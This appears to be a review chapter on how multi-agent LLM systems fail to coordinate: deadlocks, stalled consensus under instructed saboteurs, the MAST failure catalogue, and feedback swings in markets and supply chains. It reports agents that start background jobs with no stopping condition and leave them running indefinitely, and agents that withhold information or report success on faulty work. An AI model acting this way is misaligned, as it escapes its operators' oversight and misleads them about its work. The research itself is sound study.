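Coding agents often avoid holding and waiting because each works on its own copy of the code. Their conflicts appear when someone merges the copies. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Xu, 2026) examined 715 pairs of changes and found that 167 conflicted in the text of the code. In 79 of these conflicts, the two changes listed no files in common. This can happen because each list records differences from that change's own starting point, while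 the merge compares both versions with an older common ancestor. Giving each agent its own files therefore does not always prevent conflicts. The sample was stratified, so it does not show how often such conflicts arise in everyday work.

Agents' changes can also merge cleanly but fail when combined if one agent worked from outdated information about another's work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests for this kind of failure.

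Agents that share a workspace can see each other's changes sooner. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), coding agents can claim files before editing them, and pairs of agents abandoned fewer tasks than single agents, at least with the models whose command-line tools ran reliably. But a claimed file is a held resource, so the conditions for deadlock return if agents keep their own files while waiting for each other's.

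### Locks on live systems

Some resources have no separate copies for agents to work on. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on a live computer cluster. One repaired services that were running a faulty version of a program. The other created a test copy of one of these services, using settings it had read before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the test copy was left running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the test copy would have been correct.

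Databases have long prevented such errors with locks. Under two-phase locking, a program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps these locks until it finishes. Two agents can then deadlock over a single file. Both take shared locks to read it, then both decide to change it, and each waits for the other to release its shared lock.

Lyu and colleagues tested this scheme on ten tasks chosen because agents' work would collide. Two-phase locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one after another. The tasks involved heavy competition, so these figures don't measure how often agents deadlock in ordinary use. Database programs usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold them for minutes while its model generates text. Agents also tend to read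 widely, for instance by searching a whole repository, so they lock many things they never change. Removing the locks would have prevented the deadlocks, but only 13% of uncoordinated trials gave a correct result.

Database systems usually break a deadlock by cancelling one program and undoing its changes. But an agent may already have restarted a service or sent an email, which the system cannot simply undo. Even when cancelling works, it wastes everything the agent's model has generated so far.

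### Avoiding the circle

Several systems prevent circles of waiting or look for them as they run:

- In *SyncPlan* (2026), a coordinator writes plans in which agents sometimes have to wait for one another. A program draws the graph of who is waiting for whom at every step and asks the coordinator for a new plan if it finds a loop.
- *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) makes loops impossible among agents that wait for replies. When one agent asks another a question and goes to sleep, the second wakes up and stops waiting for anyone else. At least one agent is therefore always awake.
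- In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), an agent that cannot get a lock drops its operation and does not wait. Nobody can then hold and wait, but work gets lost. In 100 sessions in which GPT-4o agents edited and reviewed shared material, the system discarded the reviewer's change every time.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, drops the locks and puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs repair. The system never notifies an earlier agent of a later agent's change. Without this order, two agents could keep undoing each other's work. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. The first sets *x* to 4 and the second sets *y* to 2. If the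 first then reacts to the new *y*, it changes *x* to 1, the second has to change *y* again, and the two never finish. With a fixed order, the first agent does not react to the second one's change, so *x* stays at 4 and *y* at 2.

On the same ten tasks, CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of that of agents working one after another. It finished 1.4 times as fast but used about 15% more tokens. Its guarantee holds only if agents correctly judge which changes affect their plans. In tests with a cheaper DeepSeek model, an agent misjudged this in 5% of trials.

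## How agents fail to agree, lose information or never stop talking

In a deadlock, agents stop making progress because each waits for another. A group can also keep exchanging messages without reaching a decision, or decide without using information that one of its members had.

### What counts as consensus

Computer scientists studied agreement among machines long before language models, for example to keep several copies of a database identical. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the textbook definition. Each process in a group proposes a value, and a correct consensus procedure guarantees three properties:

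- Validity: if a correctly working process decides on a value, a correctly working process proposed it.
- Agreement: no two correctly working processes decide on different values.
- Termination: every correctly working process eventually decides.

A group makes a wrong decision if it violates validity or agreement, and no decision if it violates termination, which is a loss of liveness. Designers often have to trade one risk against the other, because a longer discussion gives the group more chance to correct a mistake but also makes it more likely to run out of time.

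Participants can also fail in different ways. A crashed participant stops responding, while a Byzantine one may do anything, including telling one colleague "yes" and another "no". The name comes from a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan by messenger even though some may be traitors.

Three participants can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose C hears "attack" from A, and B reports that A said "retreat". Either A told them different things or B is lying, but C receives the same messages in both cases and can't tell which is true. A fourth participant supplies another report, which allows the loyal ones to follow a majority. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the general rule that, if everyone can message everyone else, a procedure that guarantees agreement among *N* participants,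 *B* of them traitors (or "Byzantine"), exists if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. Agents that improvise may still fail to agree when this condition is met, because the rule only guarantees that a suitable procedure exists.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can reach consensus when they have no reason to disagree. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group plays as follows:

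1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification.
2. Having seen the numbers, each agent votes to stop or continue.
3. The game ends when at least two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

The outcome is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No number earns a higher reward than any other. Without saboteurs, the agents could solve the game almost at once if everyone adopted the lowest number announced in the first round. But they had no such rule and had to agree on a number by talking.

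| Groups without saboteurs | Runs that reached valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All groups | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Four agents, both models | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt rules out saboteurs | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |

Most failures were timeouts, in which the group made no decision, rather than wrong decisions. The prompt told agents to look at which number most of the others were proposing, but at the start there is rarely such a number, because four random whole numbers from this range all differ about 89% of the time. Agents also change their numbers simultaneously, so if two agents hold 12 and 30 and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree.

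Larger groups find it harder to agree because every agent must hold the same number. If each agent independently holds the favoured number with probability 0.95, all of them hold it 81% of the time in a group of four and 44% in a group of sixteen. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs, but 25 runs for each of their 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt make only 300. With 300 runs, the measured difference between groups of four and sixteen would have borderline statistical significance.

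The researchers attribute the drop from 75.4% to 59.1% to the mere mention of saboteurs. However, the more successful prompt stated that there were no saboteurs and that all agents were honest and cooperative. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might have given a result in between.

Both models are small and belong to the same family. In the dining philosophers problem, agents using Gemini, a stronger model, avoided deadlock when they had three rounds to talk before acting. Ruan and colleagues also report that a group of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school mathematics, 2.3 on general knowledge and 4.1 on competition mathematics. Those questions have right answers, which can help agents agree, so the result doesn't show how well the same models would agree on an arbitrary choice.

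### Saboteurs who only need to stall

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The saboteurs were weaker than fully Byzantine participants because they had to send everyone the same message. Even so, a single saboteur made valid agreement collapse. Invalid agreement remained rare, and most failures were again timeouts.

The design favoured timeouts because the saboteurs were instructed to prevent agreement and advised to keep voting to continue. They had no particular number to promote, so the experiment provides little evidence about saboteurs that try to steer a group to a chosen answer.

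Adding saboteurs also made the voting threshold harder to reach. With one saboteur, six of the nine agents must vote to stop, so the game can end even if two honest agents hesitate. With four saboteurs, eight of the 12 must vote to stop, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going until the deadline.

### Filtering out extreme values

Anand and Pappas tested a remedy from the classical theory on a similar game. Fifteen honest agents ran Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and had to hold the same whole number after a fixed number of rounds. They could not vote to stop, and any shared number counted as success.

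A program sorted the numbers in each round and removed the *B* lowest and *B* highest before the honest agents saw them, where *B* is the number of saboteurs. Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 22, 22 and 25, and two saboteurs propose 1 and 49. With *B* = 2, the program removes 1, 18, 25 and 49, leaving 20, 22 and 22. The remaining numbers always lie within the range of the honest proposals. Only saboteurs can propose a number below every honest one, so there are at most *B* such numbers, and removing the *B* lowest removes them all. The same holds for numbers above every honest one.

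The table shows how often the honest agents agreed, with ten trials per figure:

| Temperature | No saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, filter | Four saboteurs, no filter | Four saboteurs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but the filter's benefit is large and appears at every temperature. Allowing more rounds did not reliably make up for the lack of a filter. With two saboteurs and no filter, the agents agreed in 40% of trials after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30.

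Even without saboteurs, the filter raised agreement among the 15 honest agents from 60% to 100% when it removed six numbers from each end. That setting leaves only the three middle numbers, so the program removes much of the disagreement before the models answer. Because a saboteur in this game sends the same number to everyone, a fixed rule such as "adopt the middle number" would produce agreement in one round without a language model. The experiment is good evidence for building a rule into the system, but it does not show that the filter made the models better at coordinating.

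According to the classical rule, 15 honest agents are guaranteed to agree only if there are at most seven saboteurs. The filter kept working beyond that number because the saboteurs were instructed to push towards the extremes, and the filter discards extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could get past it by proposing numbers within the honest range. The filter also needs answers that a program can sort, which rules out most plans and written reports. It added little on a network where agents heard only from their neighbours, because the honest majority was already hard to disrupt.

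### When a majority is stable enough

Groups that discuss a question need a rule for when to stop. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents work on a mathematical problem whose answer is 13. At first, two answer 17 and one answers 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one agent switches from 17 to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

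The Aegean system accepts an answer only if enough agents give it for enough rounds in a row. Suppose it requires two agents and two rounds. The majority for 17 lasts only one round, so Aegean doesn't accept 17. The majority for 13 appears in the second round, and Aegean accepts 13 if that majority lasts through the third.

In two tests, a modest requirement for agreement improved accuracy, and stricter requirements brought little or no further benefit. With three models answering school mathematics questions, accuracy was 85% when the system accepted the first majority and about 98% when the majority had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. With five models working on olympiad problems, accepting any single agent's answer gave almost no correct results, while requiring three, four or all five to agree gave about 43% accuracy each time.

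Aegean also saves time by not waiting for slow agents once enough others agree. Across four question sets, it used 1.1 to 4.4 times fewer tokens than a system with a fixed number of rounds, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that system's.

A stable majority can still be wrong. Ruan and colleagues prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from round to round, but their proof assumes that an agent reading several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The debates that Choi and colleagues studied contradict this assumption. After discussing arithmetic questions, the groups were much less accurate than a vote on their first answers. A group that conforms to a shared bias would also pass the stability test quickly.

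The proof that Aegean eventually gives an answer covers agents that crash but not saboteurs, and it applies only to the basic procedure without the extra conditions. A group whose majority kept shifting would never meet those conditions, so the default settings also limit the group to five rounds.

### Messages without a fixed format

Agents in the number game could at least understand each other's proposals. In most real tasks, agents exchange free text, which may be ambiguous or leave out information the receiving agent needs.

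Ordinary programs usually exchange messages in a fixed format, so the receiving program can reject one that lacks a required field. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents writing in natural language lack this safeguard. The meaning of a message can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, note that researchers knew about coordination failures decades before language models. They see the new causes as roles described in everyday language and communication rules that nobody has formally checked.

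### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the most detailed catalogue of these failures. Six experts read 150 traces of agents at work in five frameworks, without a list of failures prepared in advance, and grouped what they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

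To cover more material, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, on tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance. The table gives each type's share of all the failures recorded:

| Category | Failure type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to finish | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
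| | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Assuming instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
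| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Agents repeating steps or failing to stop when they should made up 28.1% of failures, while agents stopping too early made up 6.2%.

Withheld information and ignored input look rare, at less than 3% together, but they may be harder to spot than repeated steps, which are visible in the log. To recognise withheld information, an annotator has to work out what one agent knew and another needed. In a comparison with human experts, the o1 model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

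The category names don't show that interaction caused the failures, since an agent working alone can also repeat a step or ignore a requirement. The category for misalignment between agents even includes cases where an agent acts differently from its own reasoning, which involve only one agent. Without these cases, the category would fall from 32.3% to about 19%.

The percentages also depend on the mix of systems. Three of the seven frameworks supplied 83% of the traces. In a smaller sample with 30 traces from each framework, the shares of the three categories were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

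Cemri and colleagues also found that the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These figures come from benchmarks that differ in difficulty, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present them as failure rates "in production".

### A login that kept failing

In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, two agents failed even though they had all the necessary information between them. A supervisor agent had access to the user's personal details, and a phone agent had the information needed to operate the phone app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with a password and an email address as the username.

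The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which said that the username was the account's phone number. But it tried the email address, and the app rejected the login. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct username and password, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong with the first username. The logins kept failing, and the agents failed the task.

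Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information, but several types of failure overlap here. The phone agent acted against documentation it had just opened, and the supervisor didn't ask for clarification. A single agent might have made the same first mistake, but when the login failed, it would have had both the documentation and the user's phone number. Dividing the work separated the error message from the information needed to interpret it.

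A standard message format might not have helped, because "invalid credentials" can be a well-formed message. Cemri and colleagues argue that agents need a better model of what information other agents have. Requiring every error report to include the relevant part of the documentation would be simpler, although they did not test this.

Researchers tested two changes to ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. One agent had been ending discussions before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed, but both changes helped without a change to the underlying model, so part of the problem lay in how the work was organised.

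MAST covers agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise there because each agent keeps its own. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs.

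### A conversation that lasted nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own computers, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Some of the tests looked for endless loops. These began with a false alarm, in which an owner shut down an agent called Flux because it seemed caught in an endless exchange with another agent. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

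The researchers then tried to create a real loop with Flux and another agent, Ash, both running the Kimi K2.5 model:

- Someone asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash finished after about three minutes.
- Ash was then to record the time of each check in a file and watch that same file for changes. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete.
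- Ash and Flux were to compare notes on their projects. Flux read its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with this supposed twin. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux resolved it after about six minutes.
- Both agents were to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

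During the long exchange, the agents gave themselves new tasks. They designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a background job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

The exchange continued because the instruction required a question in every reply, which gave the other agent a reason to write again. No message could be the last while both agents followed it. If each message had a 5% chance of being the last, a conversation would average 20 messages and would exceed 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The first request contained a stopping condition, and the same agent finished without trouble.

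No technical limit ended the exchange either. The agents ran as permanent services, and a new message could always start another turn. In a separate test, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding but answered whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues explain that Ash could not filter messages or halt its own processing, so even an agent with perfect judgement would have needed a mute function to stop responding.

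The researchers provoked this loop deliberately, so it shows that such loops can happen but not how often they would in normal use. The loop also used few tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day. The background jobs are arguably a greater concern, because they can keep running after everyone has forgotten the conversation that started them.

Developers can limit the number of messages, give background jobs an expiry date and let agents mark a message as needing no reply. A message limit guarantees that the conversation ends, but the group may not have decided anything by then. The system also needs a rule for that case, such as taking a vote or passing the question to a person.

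## How agents that react to one another cause swings and crashes

In the nine-day exchange between two chat agents, each message prompted one reply, so the activity continued without growing. But if each reaction is larger than the one that prompted it, a small disturbance can grow until something breaks.

### Feedback gain

When agents react to one another in a loop, each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor called the feedback gain. The disturbance dies out if the gain is between −1 and 1, and grows if the gain is above 1 or below −1. A negative gain also reverses the sign of the disturbance on each trip, so the system alternates between too much and too little.

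Suppose several agents look after the same stock of goods, which is 100 units short. Each agent orders enough to close a fraction *k* of the gap, unaware that the others are doing the same. With *N* agents, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *Nk*. For *k* = 0.3, the gap develops as follows, with negative numbers for a surplus:

| Round | One agent (gain 0.7) | Five agents (gain −0.5) | Seven agents (gain −1.1) |
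|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | −50 | −110 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 | 121 |
| 3 | 34 | −13 | −133 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 146 |
| 5 | 17 | −3 | −161 |

A single agent closes the gap smoothly. Five agents overshoot before settling, and with seven the swings grow every round. All the agents follow the same rule, and each would pass if tested alone. The swings die out only if *Nk* is below 2, which here allows at most six agents.

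Delay lowers this limit. Suppose the agents see the gap as it was one round earlier. They keep ordering after the gap has closed, because the goods they have already ordered don't yet show. Four agents without a delay have a gain of −0.2 and settle almost at once. With a delay of one round, the gap goes from 100 to 100, −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191, and the swings keep growing. The table shows how quickly the limit falls:

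| Delay in rounds | *Nk* must stay below | Largest stable group with *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 agents |
| 1 | 1 | 3 agents |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2 agents |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 agent |
| 5 | 0.28 | None |

With a delay of five rounds, even one agent is unstable, because it reacts to its own past corrections.

### A textbook priced at $23.7 million

In 2011, two pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, into the millions on Amazon. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes finding two new copies priced at over a million dollars each and working out the programs' rules from the daily price changes. One program set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price to 1.270589 times the first one's.

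Together, the two steps multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, a rise of about 27% per daily cycle. At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three days and takes about 51 days to rise from $135 to $23.7 million. Either program would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, because it would have changed its own price once and stopped.

Eisen guesses that the first seller wanted to slightly undercut its rival, while the second didn't own the book and needed a margin to cover buying a copy if somebody ordered one. Both aims were sensible, but neither program checked whether the resulting price was plausible. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's program then lowered its price to $134.97.

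### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). According to their findings, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), a large investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Too few buyers wanted to hold the contracts, and high-frequency traders began to buy them and quickly resell them to one another.

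These resales could make the program sell faster, because they counted as trading volume. If each contract the program sells changes hands *h* more times within the minute, the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + *h*) contracts in the next minute for each one sold. With five resales, this ratio, called the gain, is 0.54, and the program ends up selling about twice as fast as it would with none. The gain exceeds 1 only with more than ten resales per contract, so this loop probably made the selling worse without being able to make it keep accelerating by itself.

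Falling prices and departing buyers formed another feedback loop. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the futures fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. Traders who profit from price differences bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, a summary of the findings, describes how important participants withdrew and some securities then traded at absurd prices.

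Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced that the selling program started the crash. Two regulators had studied the crash for almost five months, so the dispute suggests that a crash's cause can be hard to establish even after a long investigation.

### Braking that grows down a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. A line of such cars is string stable if a small slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it can grow. The factor by which the slowdown grows or shrinks from one car to the next plays the same role as feedback gain, although the slowdown travels along a line instead of round a loop.

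In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models. They found that all were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance, meaning that a change in speed grows as it passes back along a line of cars. In their largest road test, seven identical cars with adaptive cruise control followed a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. On average, the slowdown grew by about 23% per car.

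The researchers fitted the following equation to each car, where *s* is the gap to the car in front, *v* the car's own speed and Δ*v* the speed of the car in front minus its own:

acceleration = *k*₁ (*s* − *η* − *t*ₕ*v*) + *k*₂ Δ*v*.

Here *η* is the gap at standstill, *t*ₕ is the time gap the system tries to keep, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how strongly it reacts. The fitted sensor delays were between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds. Delay is not needed to explain the instability, however. With no delay at all, the equation gives string stability only if

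*k*₁*t*ₕ² + 2*k*₂*t*ₕ ≥ 2,

and the published values put every car below 0.9 at both settings. The cars react too weakly to the speed of the car in front. They lose distance while they are still slowing down, and must then drive more slowly than that car to get it back. This is the opposite of the shared stock, where the agents together react too strongly.

Some disturbances can shrink even in a string-unstable system. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of a single luxury car, also found the system string unstable, but in simulations a line of moderate length still damped some slowdowns. Neither result shows that cruise control makes traffic worse than human drivers do, because the tests of the seven models did not compare them with people.

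### Order swings in a supply chain

Supply chains have a similar problem called the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures the effect by dividing the variability of demand at one stage by the variability at the next stage closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means variability increases away from the customer.

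Suppose every company in a supply chain wants to hold two weeks' worth of its latest orders. Customers have been buying 4 crates a week and suddenly buy 8. The retailer orders 8 crates to replace what it sold and another 8 to raise its stock, 16 in all. The wholesaler follows the same rule and orders 40, the distributor orders 112 and the factory 328. The increase above 4 crates triples at every stage. A week later the retailer orders only 8 crates, and the wholesaler, which now has more than two weeks' worth, orders none.

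The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces such swings with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, the players can't talk, and shipments usually take two weeks. Players pay for surplus stock and for orders they can't fill, and try to keep the chain's total cost low. They often forget goods they have ordered but not yet received.

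In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave the four roles to language-model agents and ran each 25-week set-up 30 times, always with the same demand.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
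| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

On average, the better agents beat people. In the best set-up, their costs were up to 80% lower than those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without help, older models did much worse, with costs roughly twice the students'. But results differed widely between identical runs, and these differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so the agents created the swings themselves.

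The researchers tried to steady the orders by asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but the runs still differed widely. They attribute this to the model's poor ordering policy, such as its habit of overreacting to unfilled orders. But a consistently bad policy would make the same mistakes in every run, so it doesn't explain why the runs differed. The remaining differences more likely come from close votes between answers, which the chain then amplifies. Long and colleagues also point out this amplification.

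Extra training worked far better. The agents practised on simulated demand, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable runs. Extreme orders persisted when each role trained a separate model on its own costs. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs information about the whole system's costs. But their best version also rewarded each agent for its own costs; the difference was that all four roles trained one shared model. Pooling the four roles' experience may therefore matter more than rewarding agents for lowering the total cost.

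Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the same game with DeepSeek and GPT agents that knew how demand varied. The agents' orders still became more variable up the chain, whereas orders set by a simple formula that tracked recent demand showed no significant amplification. The paper reports that the agents' orders were much steadier than those in human experiments. The mean variance was 29 to 58 for the agents and 1,148 to 8,434 for people, but the medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 to 31 for people. A few people with extreme swings account for most of the difference between the means.

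The two studies found different effects from sharing information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, showing agents the stocks and unfilled orders of the other stages reduced the variance in all four groups. Long and colleagues found that sharing information about stocks often made the swings worse, while showing every agent current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. Customer demand seems safer to share, because it lets agents tell a real change from another agent's reaction.

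### Price bubbles among language-model traders

In a market, expectations can feed on themselves. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a well-known experiment from 2008 with 15 language models in place of people. In each of 50 rounds, six agents forecast the price of an asset, and a formula turned their forecasts into the actual price:

price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05.

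The 3 is the asset's average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fair value. The agents earned more for more accurate forecasts. They knew the dividend, the interest rate and past prices, but not the formula or one another's forecasts.

If all forecasts rise by 10, the price rises by 9.5. So if all agents expect the last known price to continue, a deviation from the fair value shrinks by about 5% per round. If they also extrapolate, by adding *g* times the latest price change to the last price, the formula implies that deviations die out when *g* is below 1.05 and grow when it is above. Because each forecast looks two rounds beyond the last known price, an agent that expects the latest rise to repeat in both rounds has *g* = 2. With six such agents, the deviation soon grows by about 80% per round.

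Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
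| The other ten models | 0% | – | – |

Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini kept the price at or very near 60 throughout, so markets of such agents can be steadier than markets of people. More capable models were not always steadier. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it off, apparently because weaker forecasters don't extrapolate strongly enough to start one. The three steadiest models also showed signs that their training data had included the original experiment or its result. They might therefore do worse in an unfamiliar market, although familiarity does not guarantee steadiness, since o3 also recognised the experiment and always formed a bubble.

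Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. The researchers ran a market of six models 50 times, although only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 52% of the runs, sometimes after 25 calm rounds, because the normally steady models began to follow the trend when forecasting 60 no longer worked. A model's behaviour in one group did not carry over to another, as with the naming game's conventions.

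A single agent could change the shape of a bubble. In markets with five Qwen3-14B agents, adding one Gemini-3-Flash agent made prices rise and fall faster than adding a sixth Qwen agent did. The Gemini agent earned more than the others by predicting their forecasts, so the most profitable strategy for one agent made the market less stable. A GPT-5 Mini agent lengthened the average rise from 6.6 rounds to 9.2, although bubbles still formed in every run.

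Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used a more realistic market in which 20 agents traded shares at auction, with a constant fair value of 14. The price stayed very close to 14 when the agents used DeepSeek V3, but was typically off by about 11 when they used Llama 3.1 70B. Agents using the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the shares almost perfectly, so a routine model update can sharply change how a market behaves. Across the models, agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Filling half a market with agents that used a steady model often reduced mispricing, but some mixed markets were as mispriced as those using only the worse model.

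### Crashes outside the laboratory

The bubbles and order swings among language-model agents all happened in simulations. The crash of 2010 and the textbook's price spiral were real, but conventional programs caused or amplified them years before language models could trade. Saxena and colleagues, and Ouyang and Sui, write about risks to financial stability, but neither group names a real crash that language-model agents caused.

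This does not prove that there has been none. Language models already trade with real money on a small scale. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 contest that gave six models $10,000 each to trade in real markets. The argument over the 2010 findings suggests that it would be hard to establish how much such agents contributed to a crash if one did occur.

### Halts, limits, damping and turns

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too sharply. During the flash crash, a circuit breaker paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the E-Mini's price began to recover shortly afterwards. The pause gave buyers time to return, but it didn't cover individual stocks.

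A halt does not change the agents' rules, so if the seven stock-keeping agents stop for a round, their swings then resume where they left off. But a halt can cure instability caused by delay. Four agents with a one-round delay are unstable if they act every round, but if they act only every second round, they see the result of each correction before making the next, and the gain returns to −0.2.

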